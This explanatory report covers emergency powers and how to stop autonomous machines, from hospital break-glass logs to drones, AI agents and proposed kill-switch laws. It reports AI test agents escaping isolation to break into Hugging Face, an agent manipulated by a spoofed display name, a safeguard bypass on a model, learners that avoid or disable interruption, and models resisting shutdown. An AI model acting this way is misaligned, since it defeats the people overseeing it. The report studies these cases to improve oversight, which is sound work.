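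In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined a month of logs from a record system that hospitals in central Norway shared. Staff had used exceptional access to open the records of just over half of the about 99,000 patients. More than 40% of the roughly 12,000 users had used it, and the log held almost 300,000 entries. Most of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or wrong.

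Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could realistically audit such a log for misuse. At one minute per entry, a month's log would occupy about 30 people full time. Where staff gave useful reasons, these often pointed to ordinary work for which the normal permissions were too narrow. Røstad and Edsberg did not conclude that half the patients had been spied on. The hospitals had made the rule so strict that staff needed the exception to do their jobs, which made genuine emergencies hard to distinguish from routine use in the log.

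One system in one month can't show how hospitals behave in general, and software has changed since 2006. A newer experiment suggests that checking works when staff know somebody has noticed. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 employees of a large American medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged for improper access. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them, and 2% of that group improperly accessed patient records again, compared with 40% of those who received no email.

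That is a very large effect for an email. But Culbertson ran a company that sells such monitoring, and the study covered unauthorized access, not doctors breaking the glass. Warning a doctor who had a good reason could also do harm if it made the doctor hesitate the next time.

### Whether emergency powers ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and gives back only part of its new power afterwards. Each crisis leaves behind agencies, precedents and a public used to more intervention, so the next expansion starts from a higher level. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 fits this account. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended after two years, a new law had made versions of several of its powers permanent.

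The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that if every emergency permanently removed some liberty, Americans should have far less of it after two centuries of wars and panics, yet protection for speech and for criminal defendants has grown. Abraham Lincoln's wartime detentions ended, and the government later apologized for interning Japanese Americans. Posner and Vermeule also argued that anyone who believes in the ratchet must explain why judges and legislators can't withdraw a power when they can see that it has outlived its emergency.

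They are right that a general ratchet is hard to find, but the total amount of liberty in a country is a crude measure. It can grow while a particular power stays in force for 40 years. The National Emergencies Act makes this kind of persistence easier, because the president can renew an emergency with a short notice, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over a veto. Legislators may see that an emergency is out of date and still lack the votes to end it.

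The energy orders don't fully support either side. The department issued 21 orders under section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024, and then 61 in two years, according to the National Law Review. A slow ratchet would have produced steady growth, but this jump came from a new policy, and a court has since rejected the legal theory behind the plant-closure orders, much as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But the power had been broad since 1935, and its record of short, modest use did not prevent an administration from using it differently.

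### What makes an exception end

Automatic expiry mostly worked where whoever used the power couldn't renew it alone. Several bodies had to agree to continue the surveillance powers, and grid operators had to ask again for the weather orders. Where the user of the power could also sign the renewal, as with the Campbell plant and the national emergencies, the end date mainly led to renewal paperwork rather than an end to the power.

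Requiring another body to approve renewals isn't enough if the holder of the power can declare a new emergency instead. In Wisconsin, a governor's emergency ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. During the pandemic, Governor Tony Evers declared a series of new emergencies rather than relying on extensions, until the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 in March 2021 that he could not. A separate body may also keep approving renewals, as in France.

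South Africa's constitution has something close to Ackerman's scheme of ever harder renewals. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60% of the members. During the pandemic, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the powers by a month at a time, which it did for about two years. A state of emergency can suspend more rights than the disaster law can, but making its renewal harder is of little use if the government can do much the same under a power that is easier to renew.

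Burdens restrain the use of emergency powers only if they fall on the person who decides to use them. Entering a reason takes a doctor a few seconds, which the Norwegian logs suggest is too little, and the energy secretary doesn't pay Campbell's bills. Audits also deter nobody if the log is too long to read. Keeping exceptions few and having somebody check them the next day, as with Wagner, is probably a better safeguard than an unread log of 300,000 entries.

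### Renewal by machine

A machine's permission differs from these powers because software can enforce its expiry. When the battery's lease runs out, the battery stops firing, without a lawsuit or a vote. It also has no political reason to prolong its permission. But machines can renew permission far faster than officials can. The department needed 18 months for its 26 renewals, while a control post that renews a lease every five seconds makes 120 in ten minutes.

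Software has to handle renewals that frequent, so a person should have to make a separate decision at longer intervals, perhaps every ten minutes. The software could also be set to renew only while there is fresh evidence of an attack.

But if the battery's own radar supplies that evidence, one fault could both create a false target and keep the permission in force. The system would then be confirming the emergency that its own authority depends on, as the energy department did when it acted without a request from the grid operator. An independent sensor would reduce this risk, as would a maximum total duration that software can't extend.

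The findings about officials apply most directly to the decision to give the battery this authority. The ten-minute authority might end on time every night, but the standing order that lets an officer switch it on could stay in force for years after the raids have stopped. The battery's software can't prevent this, because the standing order is an ordinary emergency power that an official can renew or forget about.

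## Can a machine be stopped quickly and safely?

Even an end date that works does nothing about a machine that goes wrong in its first minute. Somebody or something has to halt it, and the harm it does before then is roughly

harm = rate × (*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(halt))

The rate is the harm the machine does each second. The four times are how long it takes to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the machine, get the order to it, and bring it to a halt.

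On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to a technician who had not copied new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the exchanges without checking whether earlier ones had already met the customer's request, and so turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

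Knight could have noticed the fault before it did any harm. In the 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, so most of the 45 minutes seems to have been spent deciding what to do. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too and increased the rate of harm.

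Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing halted trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic halt at the limit would have stopped trading almost at once. It might also have interrupted legitimate trades, because the account held positions from several sources, but that would have cost far less.

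Suppose the battery at the power station starts firing at the wrong aircraft, one missile every five seconds. The officer takes 15 seconds to notice, five to decide and one to send the order to stop. By then the battery has launched five missiles, and if each flies for 15 seconds, three are still in the air. Halving the time to notice would prevent two of those launches, while a radio ten times faster would prevent none. If the crew had loaded only six missiles, the order to stop would prevent just one launch.

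### The fastest stop and the safest stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three ways for a machine to stop. The table follows the descriptions in *Stop Categories*, a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots, and adds what each type of stop might mean for the battery.

| Category | How to stop the machine | What it might mean for the battery |
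|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Switch off everything, including the radar |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Launch nothing more, guide the missiles already in flight, then switch off |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on | Launch nothing more, but keep tracking aircraft |

Category 0 can be less safe than it sounds. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives it as an example of an uncontrolled stop, and a heavy spinning part may coast for longer without power than it would if the motor braked it. If the battery's missiles depend on its radar for guidance, cutting all the power would leave any in flight unguided. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which describes the same categories in an American standard, puts emergency stops in category 1. Category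 2 allows the quickest restart, but a fault in the controls could also restart the machine unintentionally.

A stop can cause a disaster if the machine was holding something else in a safe state. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, which its engineer parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. Hand brakes and air brakes together held it in place. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrics, as the railway's instructions directed. No locomotive was then running to supply the air brakes, so their pressure leaked away, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

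### Escalators, plants, railways and AI agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, and an escalator needs the simplest. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer, but somebody has to do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, an improvement that came almost entirely from people noticing and deciding sooner.

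Trained people also fail to use a stop. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation figure that Perez cites.

A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order. It may hold material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and closing a valve at the wrong moment could release it. Engineers therefore work out the sequence beforehand and install automatic equipment to carry it out. They often design the plant to move towards its safe state if it loses power or a signal, so that it can stop without a command.

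A train that stops becomes an obstacle to the one behind. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

Stopping a train can also leave it in a more dangerous place. On modern British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform. This works only if passengers know that somebody has received the alarm. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. An officer who presses a stop button and sees nothing change may likewise try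 something more drastic, so the machine should acknowledge the order at once.

AI agents are the hardest autonomous systems to stop because they run in several places at once. A model produces instructions, a program carries them out, and the program uses accounts and services that often belong to other companies. Halting one part may leave another running, and it may not cancel scheduled tasks or recall messages already sent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems, not switch them off. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

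However, as Perez points out, a model's output does nothing until a program acts on it, so taking away the program's passwords or cutting its connection stops the agent whatever the model produces. But the owner must know every account the agent uses, and agents can open new ones.

### Authority that runs out halfway through an action

A lease of the kind calculated earlier for the battery stops a machine that no message can reach, but it can do so at a bad moment. Suppose software at the substation is moving a district from a damaged power line to a sound one. If the software's authority expires after it has disconnected the first line but before it has connected the second, the district is left without power even though the software kept to its limit.

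Designers can avoid this by separating permission to start an action from permission to finish it. If the transfer takes 20 seconds and the authority has 15 seconds left, the software should not begin. If a transfer already under way is delayed, the software should have a short extra allowance to finish or reverse it. That allowance needs its own limit, or a faulty machine could continue indefinitely. The lease calculation for the battery already included such an allowance, because it counted the flight time of a missile launched in the last instant.

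A machine attacking people should usually break off by default. But a drone that turns away from a truck when its time expires still carries an explosive and may be short of fuel, so its commander must also choose a place where it can come down without hurting anybody.

### When a lost radio link widens authority

Some weapons gain autonomy when their radio link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of "last mile" autonomy and calls it a fail-safe, because it lets the weapon complete its mission despite jamming. But if the attack is a mistake, a fail-safe should stop the weapon when the link fails, and this feature lets it continue.

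The authority a drone has without its link varies a great deal:

- The computer on one drone used in Ukraine can choose to fly home or to fly on through the jamming until it recovers its satellite navigation signal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.
- The developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone say it can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.
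- Ukraine's Hornet can recognize a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it as a target without a connection to the pilot, as an analyst at the same institute told France 24 in a report that Modern Ghana reprinted as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

The Hornet's ability is probably still unusual. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. But software that guides a drone through the final part of its attack after the operator loses contact has spread quickly. According to the newsletter Trench Art, it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026. Soldiers have a strong reason to want it. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI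 to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that without it his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

Wood and colleagues expect the problems with such weapons to be mostly about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. Mistakes are also harder to correct with these weapons than with others, because the weapon starts making its own choices just as its operator loses the power to stop it. The enemy can also cause this change. If an army jams drones to protect a town, it activates their wider authority over that town.

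A better rule is that losing the link may narrow a machine's authority or leave it unchanged, but never widen it. A drone could still finish an attack on a target a person had chosen, but a commander who wants drones to hunt for targets beyond radio range would have to authorize that before launch.

### Points of no return

An order to stop works only before the point of no return. Before every take-off in a large aircraft, pilots calculate the speed beyond which too little runway remains to brake safely. If an engine fails above that speed, they must take off anyway. They calculate it beforehand so that they don't have to judge it while an alarm is sounding.

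The same action can have two points of no return, one for the machine and one for its operator. Ukrainian drones whose software takes over for the last 500 metres could turn away until perhaps the last second. But if jamming has cut the link, the operator can no longer stop them once the software takes over, 18 seconds before impact. If a drone searches for targets on its own for an hour after losing contact, the operator's point of no return comes an hour before impact.

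Designers can sometimes move the point of no return later. The Aegis crew in the simulator destroyed their own missile in flight, and the battery's missiles could have a similar mechanism. If the flight takes 15 seconds and the order takes one second to transmit, the officer has 14 seconds to notice a mistake and decide. The officer in the earlier example needed 20 seconds, so the first missile would still hit. The mechanism could stop only the three missiles still in flight, and their debris could cause damage where it fell.

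An order to stop should also say what happens to actions already under way. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after the crashes involving MCAS, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An order to halt a fleet of drones or software agents needs a similar clause. Without one, each machine will handle unfinished work however its programmers chose.

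### Forged and mistaken stops

A machine that obeys any order to stop will also obey an enemy's order. In a case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also target the equipment used to stop a machine. In 2017 investigators found malicious software called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had written it to reprogram the controllers that would bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency.

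Most false stops are less sinister. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate such delays, and hiding the alarms would be worse. Washington's transit authority learned this after it chose not to publicize its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

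A single false stop during a raid could lead to the loss of the station. The battery's designers could require a digital signature and a single-use number on every order to stop, as on every renewal of its lease. But an enemy who can jam the radio for 44 seconds doesn't need to forge an order, because the battery stops by itself when its lease runs out. Checking signatures can also delay a genuine order, or block it if the officer's key is lost.

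The order also needs a separate route to the machine. In *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, Atos, a technology company that sells security services, warns that a kill switch is "a false comfort" if it depends on the compromised pathway it is meant to control. For the battery, a separate route could be a wired switch that breaks the firing circuit. An enemy would have to reach the wire to use the switch, and a software fault could not override it.

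### Machines that learn from being stopped

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

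Orseau and Armstrong call a machine that learns "safely interruptible" if interruptions do not change what it learns in the long run. Its own choices must approach the best ones for the original task, as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To make this possible, they treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the machine's behaviour rather than as part of the task.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

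- Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, being stopped is worth 0, and a person stops the machine half the time. Q-learning is safely interruptible because it puts 10 into its target however often the person steps in. Sarsa is not, because it puts in 5 on average and so learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, so that after an interruption its target uses the action it would have chosen itself.

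They also prove that an idealized learner, too demanding for any real computer, can have the property. They leave open whether "policy-search" methods can have it too. These methods adjust behaviour directly, and developers now use them widely to train AI models. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues say that policy gradient, a leading policy-search method, is not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes it so. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several learners at once, which could matter for a drone swarm because stopping one drone changes what the others experience.

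The proof for Q-learning requires that, early in training, the machine sometimes ignore orders to stop, because otherwise it might never explore what lies beyond the place where people stop it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores 1/√*n* of the orders, where *n* is the number of times it has been in that situation, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. The proof also assumes that the machine can always get from any situation to any other, but an air-defense battery can't return to the situation it was in before it shot down an airliner.

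Orseau and Armstrong note that the difficulty arises when a machine keeps learning while in use. The missile battery should therefore learn only in a simulator, and its engineers should lock its behaviour before anyone loads a missile.

The way a stop works also matters, because a system may learn to disable it. In a small simulated warehouse that Leike and colleagues designed, a robot has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step takes one away. A stopped robot stays put and keeps losing points until the run ends after 100 steps. The direct route therefore earns a little less than 50 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, an average loss of more than 25. The robot can instead take a detour to press a button that disables the stop, and a learner that only maximizes its points will do so because it can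 then reach the goal every time.

An expiry date raises a different problem, because the machine can be given the date in advance. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner to prepare for a scheduled interruption so that the interruption does little damage, which they say "may require a completely different solution". A learner that acts as if nobody will ever stop it has no incentive to finish its work before its authority ends. A separate checker of the kind Oktenli proposes should therefore track the time.

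Perez reports that some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, which is another reason to cut off the program's access or break a circuit.

### Stopping each machine at the power station

The conveyor that feeds a coal-fired power station is like the escalator. Stopping it hurts nobody, and the boilers can run for a while without it. It therefore needs a cord along its whole length that stops it at once, and workers who know they should pull it.

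The shaft of a large steam turbine can bend if it stops turning while hot, so operators cut off the steam and keep the shaft turning slowly as it cools. Software that controls a turbine should carry out that sequence when its authority expires or its connection fails, rather than simply switch off.

Other equipment on the network relies on the substation relay for protection, so a lost link should not stop the relay. Before disabling it, engineers should tell the neighbouring operators and make sure that other relays can shed enough load.

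The station might also use an AI agent to order fuel, schedule repairs and send settings to the substation. Its owner should keep a list of every account the agent can use, give each account a permission that expires unless somebody renews it, and be able to cancel instructions that are waiting to take effect. A rehearsal would show whether the list is complete.

The battery needs parts of all these arrangements. A wired switch should stop new launches immediately but leave the radar running, so that the crew can guide or destroy the missiles already in flight. If the radio link fails, the battery should be allowed to fire only at drones diving at the station, and that authority should then expire. The crew should also time the whole process in drills. If five missiles always launch before the order to stop arrives, the commander could slow the battery to one missile every ten seconds. That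 would cut the number to three but give ten attacking drones a better chance of getting through.

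## Who may order a stop, and what limits that power?

An order to stop a machine is a use of emergency power. Whoever gives it overrides the people who normally decide whether the machine runs, often before anyone can check that the order is right. An official who switches off a power station's defences during a raid can do as much harm as an officer who lets them fire at the wrong aircraft. The power to stop therefore needs its own rules on what triggers it, what it covers, when it expires and how its use is reviewed.

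A battery stops firing when its permission to fire expires, but when an order to stop expires, it may fire again, whether or not anyone has repaired it. An end date on a stop order protects people who depend on the machine if an official forgets about the order, but it doesn't protect the people the machine might hurt.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Stopping AI too little has so far been more common than stopping it too much. Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each incident and classified what, if anything, had stopped the system. Perez wrote the questions beforehand, settled disagreements by fixed rules and personally decided the contested cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm.

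Perez examined 1,213 incidents after excluding those in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms or cloud providers, and 32 from an automatic cut-off inside the system.

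Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority or the technology to stop the system was missing.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
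| Autonomous systems acting over several steps | 5 | 30 |

Most of these incidents involved information, such as deepfakes and biased risk scores. A missile battery or a grid controller more closely resembles the systems in the last two rows. Giving an official the right to stop such machines may achieve little until engineers have built a way to carry out the order.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often people stop AI systems in general, because the database collects things that went wrong and probably misses many systems that somebody stopped before they did any harm. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and five needed correcting.

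The large number of legal gaps also depends on Perez's choice to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. The result for autonomous systems depends less on that choice, but it is based on only 35 incidents.

### Forty sets of rules and one stop button

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation, and the other four apply to a service or its use.

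South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The law doesn't settle which agency should act.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the person overseeing it a way to interrupt it, through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state". The organization using the system must assign someone to oversee it, and must suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

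As Perez points out, the act leaves open who may order the overseer to press the stop button, on what evidence, and who may restart the system. No public authority can order the button's use. A national authority can have an unlawful system withdrawn or disabled, but the company may first get up to 15 working days to correct the problem.

The act doesn't define a safe state either. If somebody halts a program that decides which districts to disconnect from a failing grid, the halt could reconnect every district, keep the present arrangement or hand control to simple relays. Reconnecting every district might bring down the network. The designers have to choose among these outcomes before anyone halts the program.

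### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

No US AI law lets the government halt a running model, so in June 2026 the government used its power over exports. Anthropic had just released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

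On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

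The letter gave no details of the security concern. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. A security executive cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* said the information the researchers obtained was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. But a White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

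The order was poorly matched to the danger. A model that helps people break into computers is dangerous in the hands of Americans too, but the order did not mention them. In practice, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders and infrastructure companies that were supposed to benefit from it.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organizations. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of structured return of access.

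But the department and the company negotiated the terms privately, so the next company can't tell what it would have to prove. The terms also went beyond the fault that prompted the order. According to the commerce secretary's letter, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. A company can't easily refuse such a condition when the government has just switched off its best products.

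The Atlantic Council article proposes three limits on stop orders. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June order lasted less than 30 days, so the expiry limit would not have affected it, and the written finding would have mattered most. But if the harm must already be ongoing, the government can't act on a clear warning.

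### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill that would give the government an explicit power to stop AI systems. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) justifies the bill on the grounds that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

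The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

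The incident must already have occurred, but it need not have hurt anyone. It would qualify if a model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down or concealed its abilities from a monitoring system. Unintended conduct also qualifies if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage.

The definition may still miss both incidents the sponsors cite. It mostly covers what a model does against its developer's wishes, but the worry in June was that people would misuse Fable 5. It also excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out. A court might decide that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by saying so in the bill.

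A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Requiring the company to obey first is reasonable if the model may be dangerous, but the secretary could reject a petition without reading it, simply by not answering. Court review could be slow, as it was for the first Campbell power plant order.

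Unlike the Campbell order, a stop under this bill would have no end date. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting the system, so the secretary could keep a repaired model switched off by doing nothing. Even the AI Guardrails Act's waiver for an autonomous weapon would need to be renewed every year.

The bill partly addresses the harm a stop can do. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The secretary must also consider requiring a way to move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The part on emergency orders does not repeat these duties, though a court might read them into the word "proportionate".

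A power company that relied on the model would receive notice of the order only "to the extent practicable", and the bill gives it no right to petition or appeal. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but need not consult the departments of defense or energy, which would know more about what might fail.

### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous uses of the most powerful models. The draft bill Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, which Politico revealed on October 16, 2026, would keep that authority narrow. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously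 injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Even then, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it.

This draft could stop a model before it did any harm, and the government would first have to show a judge its evidence, which it never had to do in June. But the process would be slow, because outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to prepare a case. The thresholds are also so high that a model about to kill 40 people and do $900 million in damage would fall below both.

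Anthropic has an interest in a narrow power, since the government used a broad one against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

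Older safety laws differ on whether an agency must go to court to stop a dangerous activity. Perez notes that a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the secretary of labor must ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most 60 days. The Clean Air Act's approach seems better for AI, because the agency can act when there is no time for a judge but has to justify a longer stop.

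A court can't always keep an agency from reissuing a stop order that the court has blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first ban. A law on stopping AI could prevent this by forbidding a second order based on the same evidence.

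### Orders to infrastructure providers

An order to the developer may not be enough to stop an AI agent, because other companies may run parts of it. A similar problem arose with Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers volunteered to work together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

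Perez therefore proposes an emergency power over infrastructure providers, such as companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency overseeing the AI system could order them to interrupt specified activity when this was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users;
- state its reasons;
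- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- set the conditions for restarting and say who may certify that the system meets them.

Anyone affected could get a prompt review. A plan drawn up before the system went into use would also bind every company whose help a stop requires.

Perez doesn't say how long the short period should be. A cloud company may also be unable to stop an agent's dangerous activity without interrupting a hospital's software on the same servers. Drawing up the plan would at least reveal this before an emergency.

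| Power to stop | Trigger | Who decides | End date | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | National security concern, no details given | Commerce Department | None published | Privately negotiated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | None | No rule |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | None reported |
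| Atlantic Council proposal | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Executive branch | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | No rule |
| Perez's proposal | Need to avert serious, imminent harm | Agency overseeing the system | Short period, renewable on a fresh showing | Conditions set in the order |

### Should restarting be harder than stopping?

US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, before anyone had officially established the cause. They set no return date and kept it grounded for 20 months, until they had approved the repairs. Stopping the aircraft was therefore much easier than restarting it, and there is a good argument for applying the same rule to many machines.

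The argument compares two mistakes. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a faulty machine running, *C* the harm from stopping a sound one, and *p* the probability that the machine is faulty. Stopping it does less harm on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

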